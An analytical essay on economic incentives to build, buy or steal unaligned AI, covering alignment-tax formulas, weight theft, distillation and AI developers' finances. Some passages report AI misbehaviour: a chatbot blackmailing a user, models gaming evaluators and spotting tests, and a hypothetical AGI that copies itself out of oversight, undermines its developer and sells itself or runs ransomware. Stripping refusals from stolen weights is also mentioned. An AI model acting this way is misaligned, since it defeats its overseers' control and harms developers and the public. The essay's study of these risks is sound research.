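# Economic incentives to build or steal unaligned advanced AI systems

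## What "unaligned" means and how the choice can be written down

Companies build advanced AI systems to do work such as writing software or answering customers' questions. A system is usually called aligned when it does what people intend and does not cause harm they would object to, and unaligned when it falls short of that. Many people who study the risks of AI fear that developers would build unaligned systems and keep running them, and that criminals or foreign governments would go to some trouble to steal them. It is not obvious why anyone would want such a system, because if it works against its owner, the owner pays both to run it and for the damage it does.

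Few people will buy a household robot that smashes crockery, so its maker will fix it even if no regulator intervenes. The incentives are less clear for a system that does excellent work for months and occasionally does something its owner would have forbidden, because switching it off means losing that work. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, gives the example of a system that optimises aggressively for mining coal. It may earn a coal company good money in the short term, but it may later gain enough resources and control to mine coal on a destructive scale, harming the company's own people along with everyone else. Whether anyone would want such a system depends on what is wrong with it, whether the buyer knows, and who bears the harm.

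### Misaligned systems and systems without safeguards

The word "unaligned" covers two conditions that attract different buyers. A misaligned system pursues ends that its operator does not want. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that the humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. One of its examples is an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, which neither the company nor the user had intended.

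A system without safeguards does what its user asks, including harmful things that a safeguarded model would refuse. Safeguards include training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests and separate filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. A model without them may still be perfectly obedient, and the harm comes from what people ask it to do. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify such harm under malicious use, and harm from misalignment under malfunction.

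Hardly anybody wants a misaligned system for its own sake, but people accept one because the aligned version costs more, arrives later or does not exist. By contrast, buyers may pay for a model precisely because it lacks safeguards. Such a model is more useful to a fraudster who wants it to write fraudulent letters, and to a security tester whose legitimate requests a more cautious model keeps refusing. A model can also be misaligned and lack safeguards, in which case it may act against the fraudster who bought it.

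*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes a related distinction between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it accomplishes its operator's goals, while social alignment concerns its effects on larger groups, including harm to outsiders. A model without safeguards that is operated by a fraudster is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The distinction matters for incentives because operators have a selfish reason to pay for direct alignment. Social alignment problems, according to Korinek and Balwit, typically arise from conflicts between individual and group goals, which better engineering alone will not settle. They look to governance to enforce existing norms on developers and operators and to set new norms for AI systems themselves.

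Real choices will sometimes fit both misuse and misalignment. AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* describes a hypothetical business owner, Bob, who knowingly picks a system that doesn't share his values because it makes his business thrive. The outcome is "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". One could call this misuse, because Bob knew what he was choosing, or misalignment, because the strange values that end up satisfied are the system's. It may even count as an accident on the part of the manufacturers or legislators who let Bob make the decision. The two terms are therefore better used to describe the condition of the system than to assign blame.

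### Known and hidden misalignment

Bob knew the system was misaligned when he bought it. An owner who knows this can pay less for the system, give it fewer permissions, have staff check its work, or wait for a better one. He can also decide that the arrangement suits him. Employers do not need staff to share their goals, as long as the staff are better off doing the job than taking the alternatives. People dispute how far this comparison applies to AI, because a worker with ordinary abilities has good reason to keep a bargain, while a system far more capable than the people around it might one day have little reason to.

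Hidden misalignment differs because the buyer believes the system is aligned and pays full price. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, developers may train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems given feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A developer who looked only at the evaluators' ratings would have seen an improvement and spent more money on the same training. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from sound training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A developer could not have detected this problem from the agent's earlier record, because going to that spot had always meant collecting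 the coin.

Testing catches some hidden misalignment, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. People who buy a system with hidden misalignment want an aligned one, which the seller has failed to supply, perhaps without knowing it. Incentives therefore affect how hard developers and buyers look for faults. Finding a fault may lower the price or delay the launch, which gives a developer some reason to look less hard, though a fault that surfaces once customers are using the system may cost far more.

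Most real owners are probably somewhere between Bob and the deceived buyer. They suspect that something may be wrong but cannot say how likely it is.

### What weights are, and how a system changes hands

A buyer or thief can act on any of this only if he can get hold of the system, and whether he can depends on the unusual form AI models take. A modern model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A further stage uses fewer chips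 and a great deal of human labour to refine the model's behaviour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

The developer ends up with a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with producing them. RAND, an American research organisation that has studied how developers might protect weights, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work because they condense large investments in data, algorithms and computing. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, the head of information security at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that he spends almost half his working time on "protecting that one file".

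The same fact makes safeguards fragile once someone else has the weights. Filters are separate software around the model, so a person who copies only the weights doesn't get them. Refusals learned in training are copied with the weights, but Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that an attacker could remove them with further training. Someone who obtains an aligned model can therefore turn it into a system without safeguards for far less than it would cost to build one.

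A system, or much of its ability, can reach someone who did not train it in four ways. Usually, the developer sells it or gives it away. Most customers buy access, which means they send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. The weights stay on those computers, and the developer can filter requests or close an account. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The developer of such an open-weight model has no practical way to recall the copies.

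Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, free of the developer's monitoring. He still needs chips to run it, and Banerjee doubts that he would learn much about how to build the next model, since the weights reveal the architecture and little else.

In distillation, someone collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them, which requires no break-in. Distillation can be very cheap. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its DeepSeek-V3 on the reasoning of its own larger model R1 for about $10,000, not counting the cost of V3's original training. Other researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Because distillation requires an existing strong model, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities from models whose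 owners keep the weights private.

Finally, the system might copy itself out. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, discuss an imaginary company, Alpha, whose system, Alice, escapes oversight by uploading a copy of itself to the internet. The copy includes Alice's weights, which hold much of the value Alpha's investment produced, so a rival company could have reason to buy it. Bengio and colleagues note that the opportunity depends on where a system is deployed, since one with access to cloud computing has ways to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Theft and distillation can target a perfectly aligned model, but a system that copies itself against its developer's wishes is already misaligned, so whoever ends up running the copy has reason to doubt that it will serve them any better than it served Alpha.

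### Writing the choice down

Suppose a developer can run either an aligned or an unaligned version of the same system. Let *V* be the value of the work the system would do if alignment had no drawbacks and the system never misbehaved. People in the field call the drawbacks of alignment the alignment tax. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial explains that the word "tax" can mislead, because the drawbacks include extra developer time, extra computing and lower performance as well as extra spending. Let *t* be the share of *V* lost because alignment makes the system less capable, *a* the money alignment costs, and *d* what the owner loses by launching later.

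The unaligned version avoids these costs and brings others. Its misbehaviour spoils a share *s* of the work, through botched tasks and hours of checking. It also exposes the owner to a private loss *h*, the harm that he can expect to pay for himself in damages, fines or departing customers. The net values are then:

- aligned version: *V* − *tV* − *a* − *d*
- unaligned version: *V* − *sV* − *h*

*V* appears in both lines and cancels, so an owner who looks only to his own gain prefers the unaligned version when

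*tV* + *a* + *d* > *sV* + *h*.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Its last column replaces the owner's private loss with the social loss, which is the total harm to everyone, including the owner.

| | Aligned version | Unaligned version, as the owner counts | Unaligned version, as society counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work, *V* | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Performance lost to alignment, *tV* | −5 | | |
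| Money spent on alignment, *a* | −3 | | |
| Delay, *d* | −4 | | |
| Work lost to misbehaviour, *sV* | | −6 | −6 |
| Expected loss from harm | | −2 | −50 |
| Net value | 88 | 92 | 44 |

The owner gains 4 by choosing the unaligned version, and society as a whole ends up 44 worse off than with the aligned one. Economists call the 48 units of harm that he leaves out of his sum an externality, because they fall on people other than the one who decides. His preference is weak, however. He would switch if courts or customers raised his private loss from 2 to more than 6, or if misbehaviour spoiled more than a tenth of the work.

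The formula also covers the extremes that markovial describes. If alignment requires no sacrifice, the left side is zero and nobody has a reason to run a misaligned system. If alignment makes the system useless, *t* equals 1 and the choice is between the unaligned version and no system. An owner may face much the same choice today if nobody yet knows how to build the aligned version, since *a* and *d* are then open-ended.

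Missing safeguards affect the sum differently because *s* can be negative. Suppose a fraudster gains 20 more from a model that refuses nothing, and again expects a private loss of 2. The unaligned version is worth 118 to him, and he would choose it even if alignment were free. Research that makes alignment cheaper can therefore reduce demand for misaligned systems without reducing his demand for a model without safeguards.

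Whether owners grow more careful as systems become more valuable depends on which costs grow with *V*. In the example, misbehaviour takes 6 per cent of the work and alignment takes 5, so if the other costs stayed fixed, the owner would prefer the aligned version once *V* passed 500. But delaying a more valuable system forgoes more income. If *d* is always 4 per cent of *V*, the owner prefers the unaligned version at every value of *V*. Among the pressures on deployment, Bengio and colleagues list the expectation that early adoption confers a lasting advantage, which would raise *d* further.

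When misalignment is hidden, the owner can only enter his own estimate of the expected loss. If he thinks there is a one in ten chance that a system has the faults in the table, he enters 0.8 instead of the table's 8 and values the system at 99.2. An aligned version is valued at 88, so the extra assurance looks like a poor purchase. He may be right about the odds, but if he is wrong, the formula will give him the wrong value even though he was not reckless.

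A thief adds the cost of theft and compares the stolen model with whatever he could get without stealing. The developer has already paid for the training and for whatever alignment the model has. The thief's *V* is usually smaller than the developer's, because he may lack the chips, engineers, customers and legal cover that turn weights into profit. Banerjee observes that if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, the frontier's weights add little. Suppose that a stolen model would be worth 60 to a thief after accounting for its misbehaviour, that stealing it would cost 15, and that a free open-weight model would be worth 50 to him. The theft would net 45, so he would do better to use the open-weight model.

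## What a powerful AI is worth to someone who did not build it

In the example of the thief, the values of 60 for a stolen model and 50 for a free one were arbitrary. How much someone else's model is worth to him depends on what else he owns and how soon everyone has something as good. Xu and Shulman explored this question in 2021 through a deliberately extreme case. In their example, the company Alpha has spent a trillion dollars training Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A copy of Alice has escaped and can offer itself to a buyer.

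### The rogue employee

Xu and Shulman challenge the story that an escaped copy would outgrow Alpha and take over the world because it avoids the alignment tax. Alpha starts with between a hundred and a million times as many resources as the copy, so the tax would have to be very large for the copy to catch up.

Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who goes rogue at a trillion-dollar hedge fund, an investment firm that trades on secret strategies. The employee has $100 million, a ten-thousandth of what the fund has. They estimate that even if unethical methods let him grow his money twice as fast as the fund each year, he would need 13 years to catch up. This assumes that the gap halves every year, since thirteen halvings nearly close a ten-thousandfold gap. Doubling the growth rate would normally close it much more slowly. A commenter called Hoagy calculated that if the fund earned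 5 per cent a year and the employee 10, he would need 189 years (compounding both rates exactly gives 198). Hoagy added that a fund can grow much faster when outsiders invest in it, and gave the asset manager BlackRock as an example.

On any of these figures, the employee would be a distant threat if he had only his own money. But he also knows the fund's strategies, and a hedge fund is valuable largely because it can outperform the market. Xu and Shulman suggest that his knowledge may be worth closer to 10 per cent of the fund's wealth than to 0.01 per cent, and other hedge funds would pay for it. The escaped copy of Alice is in a similar position. Alpha expects much of its earnings to come from Alice's weights, and the copy has all of them.

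### What a rival would pay

Suppose a rival company, Beta, wants to enter the market that Alpha has to itself. Xu and Shulman think Beta would pay Alice less than the trillion dollars it could spend training its own Alice, because the market becomes less profitable once there are two sellers. They assume that a monopoly would be worth one to three times the training cost, that competition would halve the profits, and that Beta would take between 10 and 50 per cent of the market.

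| In billions of dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training Alice | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value of a monopoly | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Profit left after competition halves it | 500 | 1,500 |
| Beta's share of that profit | 50 | 750 |

The post gives a range of $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. The lower figure includes the halving, but the upper one omits it and takes half of the full $3 trillion. Correcting this lowers the upper figure to $750 billion, so Beta would pay between a twentieth and three quarters of what Alice cost to train. Xu and Shulman say the price might even exceed the training cost, for example if better AI had made computer hardware more expensive. On the corrected figures, hardware prices would have to rise considerably for that to happen.

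Beta's share depends on many things besides the quality of the model. Customers may stay with Alpha out of habit, courts may act against pirated technology, and people may distrust a rogue AI. But Beta might operate in a country that export controls prevent Alpha from serving, or already own robots, chip factories or a workforce that can supervise AI. In those cases, its entry would make the whole market larger.

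The assumption that competition halves profits is probably the weakest. Ben Pace, replying under the post, noted that two competitors can cut profits by much more than half, because each can keep undercutting the other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu acknowledged that he was unsure how this plays out. In theory, perfect competition drives the price down to the cost of serving one more customer, which is very low for software. He had looked briefly for real data and found none. If competition left 5 per cent of the monopoly profit instead of half, the table would end at $5 billion and $75 billion. Pace still expected Beta to enter, because even a much smaller profit is better than none.

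Alpha would lose far more than Beta would gain. In the low estimate, the monopoly is worth $1 trillion. Beta's entry cuts the total to $500 billion, of which Alpha keeps between 50 and 90 per cent. Alpha thus loses between $550 billion and $750 billion, while Beta gains between $50 billion and $250 billion. Alpha would therefore outbid Beta for the escaped copy if it could be sure of getting the only one, but Alice could take the money and keep another copy.

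The valuation also assumes that a monopoly is worth only a few times the training cost. Xu and Shulman support this by quoting Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If somebody can raise a sum *X* to train a system that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half of *X* for a less powerful system that would still transform the world. The earlier investor would have collected six months of enormous profits. Investors who foresee this will compete to fund each stage, bidding up the price of chips and researchers. Training a powerful model might then return three times the investment, but not thirty.

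The weights of an AGI would be worth an enormous amount of money. If most economic activity came to depend on such systems, investors would put a sizeable part of the world's wealth into them, and any escaped copy would be worth a fraction of that amount. This assumes that investors predict AGI's value correctly and can raise the money in time. If they underestimate that value, training will cost little compared with what the weights can earn, and a buyer who understands this could profitably pay many times the training cost.

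### An AI that offers itself

Two commenters on the post objected to measuring Alice's prospects in resources at all. Donald Hobson argued that resources are not a fixed quantity that grows only through slow reinvestment. A company can own money and equipment on paper while someone else benefits from them, and world power might depend on being first to a discovery that needs only an insight and common laboratory equipment. Daniel Kokotajlo compared Alice to the conquistadors, who conquered far larger societies with small forces. He named three from one small region in a single generation, which he thought was too many to explain by luck.

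Kokotajlo also listed ways in which Alpha's position is worse than it looks. The copy of Alice still inside the company might refuse to work or quietly undermine Alpha's plans, and Alpha may be unable to buy its full cooperation at any price. Laws and ethical rules also constrain Alpha more than they constrain the runaway. Alpha does have one non-financial advantage, which is that it may find it easier to get a government to use force.

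If these objections are right, Alice is more dangerous, but it is also worth less to a buyer. If Alice can work against Alpha, it can also work against Beta once Beta buys a copy. Kokotajlo observes that Alice controls its own intellectual property because it decides what its weights do. Beta might retrain the weights, but it would have trouble confirming that the retraining had worked, because hidden misalignment is hard to rule out by testing. Like any owner of a misaligned system, Beta should therefore subtract from Alice's value the work that misbehaviour would spoil and the harm Beta itself might suffer. A desperate company might still buy Alice when a more secure company would decide the risk was too great.

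The two sides would also find it hard to trade. Beta wants to see what it is buying before it pays, but once it has the weights it has little reason to pay. Alice could demonstrate its abilities from computers it already controls and ask for the money first, but Beta would then have to trust a seller that can sell the same weights to everyone else, and each further sale would lower the value of the earlier ones. An ordinary seller of trade secrets faces similar difficulties, but has a legal identity and property that a court can reach.

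*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law article, proposes that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm done to them, as corporations already can. It argues that these rights would allow many small, mutually beneficial transactions over a long period, and that both sides would come to gain more from trade than from conflict. The rights would not make Alice's sale lawful, because Alpha would still own the weights. But the idea of small transactions suggests a more workable bargain, in which Alice keeps its weights on computers it controls and sells its labour by the day, so that neither side ever has much at stake. Beta would not get the weights, and would get the work only for as long as Alice chose to supply it.

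Commenters also doubted that Alice needs an established company as its customer. One, Pattern, noted that the rogue employee could start his own fund, and that an escaped AI could make money illegally, for example by breaking into computers and encrypting their data for ransom. Alice would then earn money from its own abilities without having to convince Beta of anything. It would still need hardware to run on, and a thief who stole the weights would also need hardware to run them.

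### What developers' revenue and valuations measure

Investors value the leading AI developers at about a trillion dollars each, though nobody has yet spent that much on one model. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the top of the offering's price range, the company would be worth $1.4 trillion, or close to $1 trillion without options and other potential shares, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The offering raised $81 billion, more than any before it, and after a rocky start the shares rose to 45 per cent above the listing price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest financing, less than it had sought.

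| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | about $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Valuation | up to $1.4 trillion (top of the offering's price range) | $1.25 trillion (latest financing) |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | about $900 billion | about $750 billion |

Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year, so a fast-growing company has not yet earned that amount. Anthropic's actual revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue had been at roughly the same level for two months, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company expected to burn $45 billion in cash over the year.

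These figures are rough guides to *V*, the value of a system's work. Revenue understates *V* in one respect, since customers presumably gain more from the work than they pay for it. But revenue overstates what a thief could keep, because most of it covers costs that the thief would also face. Valuations are even rougher guides, because they can fall when investors change their minds about a company's future, even when its models are no less capable. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event.

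A buyer of the shares gets a claim on every later model, whereas a thief gets one set of weights. Applying Xu and Shulman's method to a short-lived product shows the difference. El Cronista cites a report by Inviu that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. That is about $13.6 billion. Computing costs were 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year, and if the same held in the third quarter, about $6 billion would have remained before other expenses. If these models kept earning at that rate for six months, the total would be $12 billion. If competition halved that and a rival captured 10 to 50 per cent of the remainder, the weights would be worth between $600 million and $3 billion to the rival.

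This estimate is crude. Growth and the share of computing that goes into future models would raise it, while salaries, deeper price competition and the difficulty of selling stolen goods would lower it. Even if the true value is several times higher, it is a small fraction of $1.4 trillion. The amount is still easily enough to interest a rival or a well-organised thief who thinks he can avoid the consequences.

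The accounts also bear on Christiano's argument. The $13.6 billion from one quarter is far more than three times the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues estimate it costs to develop a leading system, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss in that quarter. The cost of one model leaves out the research behind it, the staff, and the chips that serve customers. When these are included, the apparent extraordinary return disappears, at least for now, which is roughly what one would expect if developers were bidding against one another for the same chips and researchers.

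### Chips, customers and the rest of the company

Someone who holds a model's weights also needs what economists call complementary assets to profit from them. For AI, the most expensive of these are chips. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. That is on the order of a thousand times the cost of developing a leading model from scratch. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* describes a $110 billion contract with Amazon that runs until 2036, and reports that Anthropic lists failure to secure enough computing power among its major risks. A thief who wanted to serve customers on a similar scale would have to find chips in the same market and explain to a cloud provider what he wanted them for.

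How much a shortage of chips hurts someone who did not build the model depends on what he plans to do with it. Competing with Anthropic for thousands of corporate customers would take a huge number of chips. Using the model to look for weaknesses in a few valuable targets, or to write fraudulent letters, would take far fewer, though it may also bring in much less money.

The most eager buyer would be someone who already has chips but lacks a good model to run on them. Goel notes in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic must make many of its computing payments even if demand falls short, and any developer with similar contracts is in the same position. If such a developer's own model disappoints, it still has to pay for idle chips, so running a better model on them adds little to its costs. It would therefore gain more from a rival's weights than an outsider who had to rent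 everything. It would also have more to lose if anyone found out, since it has shareholders, assets and a reputation. A government that owns data centres and does not fear foreign courts would have less reason to worry about being found out.

Customers are the other large asset. Financial Express reports that by the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months but that the cost of switching supplier does not fade similarly. Customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their compliance procedures and their systems for testing and releasing software, so they will not immediately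 switch to a better model elsewhere. If PitchBook is right, a thief who sells access to an identical model will win few of these customers.

There is some evidence that customers switch more readily. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that many customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost of financial commentary and so a weak source, describes a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after it released GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its users can change models more easily than a bank that has built its procedures around one supplier,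 so the chart probably overstates how readily customers in general switch. Still, it suggests that part of the market would go to whoever has the best model, if they could sell it openly.

A thief usually can't sell to large companies, because they want contracts, support and somebody to sue, and their lawyers will ask where the model came from. Some rivals have found it easier to benefit from Anthropic's models by paying to use them. Mint reports that, by Anthropic's estimate, 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that trained their models on the answers. Such a developer compares the price of the weights with the price of continuing to buy answers, and also considers what else it could do with the weights.

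### How long a lead lasts

The Inviu figure indicates that recent models earn most of the money, but older ones may still be useful, since customers may move to the newest version as soon as their supplier offers it. OpenAI's experience is better evidence that a lead expires, because it involved a new model that customers liked less. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September. The next model, GPT-6.2, had a more mixed reception, and according to Hindustan Times annualised revenue ended November nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook.

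Anthropic's growth also slowed in 2026. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by 47 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, thezvi links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in practical use, but also mentions claims that use is seasonally lower in those months. Growth of 47 per cent in a quarter would be exceptional in most industries, so a developer that falls behind for a while can still do very well. But a developer has new models on the way, unlike a thief who can't train a successor to the stolen one.

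Falling prices further shorten the useful life of stolen weights. Freedom Bunker says that OpenAI began cutting prices in June to defend its share. Profit can fall much more sharply than price. Suppose a task sells for $1.00 and uses 40 cents' worth of computing, leaving the seller 60 cents. If competition halves the price and the cost of computing stays the same, he keeps 10 cents, losing five sixths of his profit. Cheaper computing would offset some of the loss, but every competitor would benefit from it too.

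The thief's earlier calculation, 60 against 50, did not account for time. Suppose a newly released model would earn him $12 million more in its first month on the market than the best free model would on the same chips, and that free models then catch up steadily.

| Month after release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra profit over a free model, $ million | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

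The whole lead is worth $42 million, but the thief is unlikely to collect all of it. If he gets the weights two months after release and spends another month setting them up, he starts in the fourth month and earns an extra $12 million. If the theft and preparation cost $10 million, he gains $2 million. Another month's delay would cut the extra earnings to $6 million, and he would lose $4 million overall. He may do better to spend nothing and use the free model.

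A model can be worth more to a thief if it is unreleased, because nobody can buy it. Suppose the developer finishes the same model but holds it back for six months, and the thief has it running after one. If the makers of free models progress through their own research, they catch up on the same schedule whether or not the developer releases it. The thief then starts in the second month of that schedule and earns $30 million, or $20 million after costs. But if the makers of free models depend on learning from what leading developers release, the thief keeps the full advantage of $12 million a month for the remaining five months, then earns the whole $42 million after release. His total is $102 million, or $92 million after costs, and each further month of delay would add $12 million.

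Anthropic's Mythos is a real example of a model with restricted access. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, a personal blog post (eido-askayo, 2026), reports that Anthropic extended its Glasswing programme in June to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, so they could use the model in security work. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, perhaps without similar safeguards. If that forecast was sound, the lead was closer to the first case than to the second. The selected organisations could also use the period to repair weaknesses in their software, which would make the model less useful to an attacker each month.

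But the need for secrecy limits what the thief can do with such a model. If he offers the public a service that no known system could provide, he practically reveals the theft. He has to use the model himself or sell to customers who keep quiet, so he may not earn the extra $12 million a month. An unreleased model may therefore suit an intelligence agency better than a criminal who wants to sell subscriptions.

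A stolen model may be most useful to a rival developer, because a model that helps with research can stay useful long after others have overtaken it. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, and thezvi reads the company's prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan. Suppose a rival used a stolen model to finish its next system a month early, and that system would earn $100 million a month. The rival would gain $100 million before costs, about as much as the thief in the example earned in his most favourable case, without having to sell the stolen model's work. That assumes the stolen model speeds up the whole project, which it might not do even if it wrote most of the code. The rival's own models also write code, so the stolen one is worth only the extra time it saves.

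## What alignment costs a developer

In the last example, a month's head start was worth $100 million to the rival developer, so it would give up about that much by spending an extra month aligning its system. Delay is only one part of the alignment tax, which for most systems is probably between zero and enough to make the system useless.

For the cases in between, markovial describes two responses from a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. Companies and governments can become more willing to accept the tax, which means holding a system back until it is aligned. Or researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or making other kinds easier to align. Reducing the tax also makes developers more willing to accept it.

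### Performance, money and time

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the tax into performance, development and time to deployment, which correspond to *tV*, *a* and *d* in the owner's sum. Leike led the safety team at OpenAI at the time, and most of his figures come from InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model that follows instructions. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer.

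Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it has to write four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent. The correct figure is 30 per cent, because the unaligned model also writes one answer to each task, so only three of the four are extra.

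Measured this way, the tax is easy to compare with profit. The last section described a task that sold for $1.00 and used 40 cents' worth of computing. A 10 per cent tax adds 4 cents to the cost, so the seller keeps 56 cents instead of 60. Once competition halves the price to 50 cents, the seller's profit before the tax is 10 cents, and the tax takes 40 per cent of it.

This is why Leike thinks that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers can move to a competitor whose model is similarly capable but less aligned, and those who use a model through an API can switch easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safeguards hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and gained more users, though Leike acknowledges that the products differed in other ways. A developer without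 competitors would still have some reason to avoid the tax, because customers pay less for a weaker model.

The alignment tax is sometimes negative. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and so cost far more to run. Customers pay for this kind of alignment. Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may add to the tax.

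His rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on model size, so the percentage could fall as models become more expensive. However, developers may assign larger teams to larger models.

OpenAI also needed about nine months to align GPT-3, though by the end of 2022 it could produce a fairly good model in three by reusing data and code. Three months is still a long time if, as the figures for Anthropic suggest, models less than six months old earn most of the revenue. Developers also lose time when they pause training or shelve a release after a system misbehaves. Leike warns that reusing the old process will stop helping once models do work that people struggle to judge, because developers will then need new ways to evaluate that work.

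Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made a stronger claim about time in 2017. He compared two projects with the same ideas and computing resources. One cuts every corner to build an unaligned superintelligence, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25 per cent chance of success. He argued that the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the careless project needed two, and at least twelve if the careless project needed ten.

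A careful team has to build tools for inspecting and monitoring the system, wait for people to approve important steps, and stop whenever something unexpected happens. It doesn't know which part will fail, so it has to strengthen all of them. Yudkowsky compares this to how NASA has written almost error-free software, at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

Such comparisons make it plausible that alignment takes longer, but they can't establish a figure of 50 per cent for AI. Some alignment work also makes a system more useful, as it did with InstructGPT, so a careless project might do part of it anyway.

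### The tax as an angle

Developers usually discover a performance tax by testing a model before and after alignment. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a definition that might let them predict it before training.

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in others makes it better at tasks such as mathematics or programming. The assumption has some support, since earlier researchers found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request. The task directions span what Young calls the capability subspace. Training can move the point only a limited distance, the budget *B*, because developers penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point.

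The tax rate is the squared length of the projection of a unit vector in the safety direction onto the capability subspace. It is 0 if the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction, and 1 if it lies entirely within the subspace.

Suppose there is only one capability, at an angle α to the safety direction. The greatest gain in safety, *S*, that a developer can get for a given change in capability, *C*, is

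*S* = *C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − *C*²).

When the safety and capability directions are 60 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.5, so the tax rate is 0.25. With a budget of 1, the developer can gain 0.866 in safety without changing capability. If the developer spends the whole budget on safety, safety rises by the full 1 and capability also rises by 0.5, because the two directions point partly the same way. At 120 degrees, the tax rate is still 0.25, but spending the whole budget on safety lowers capability by 0.5.

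| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Change in capability if the whole budget goes to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.866 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.866 | −0.5 |
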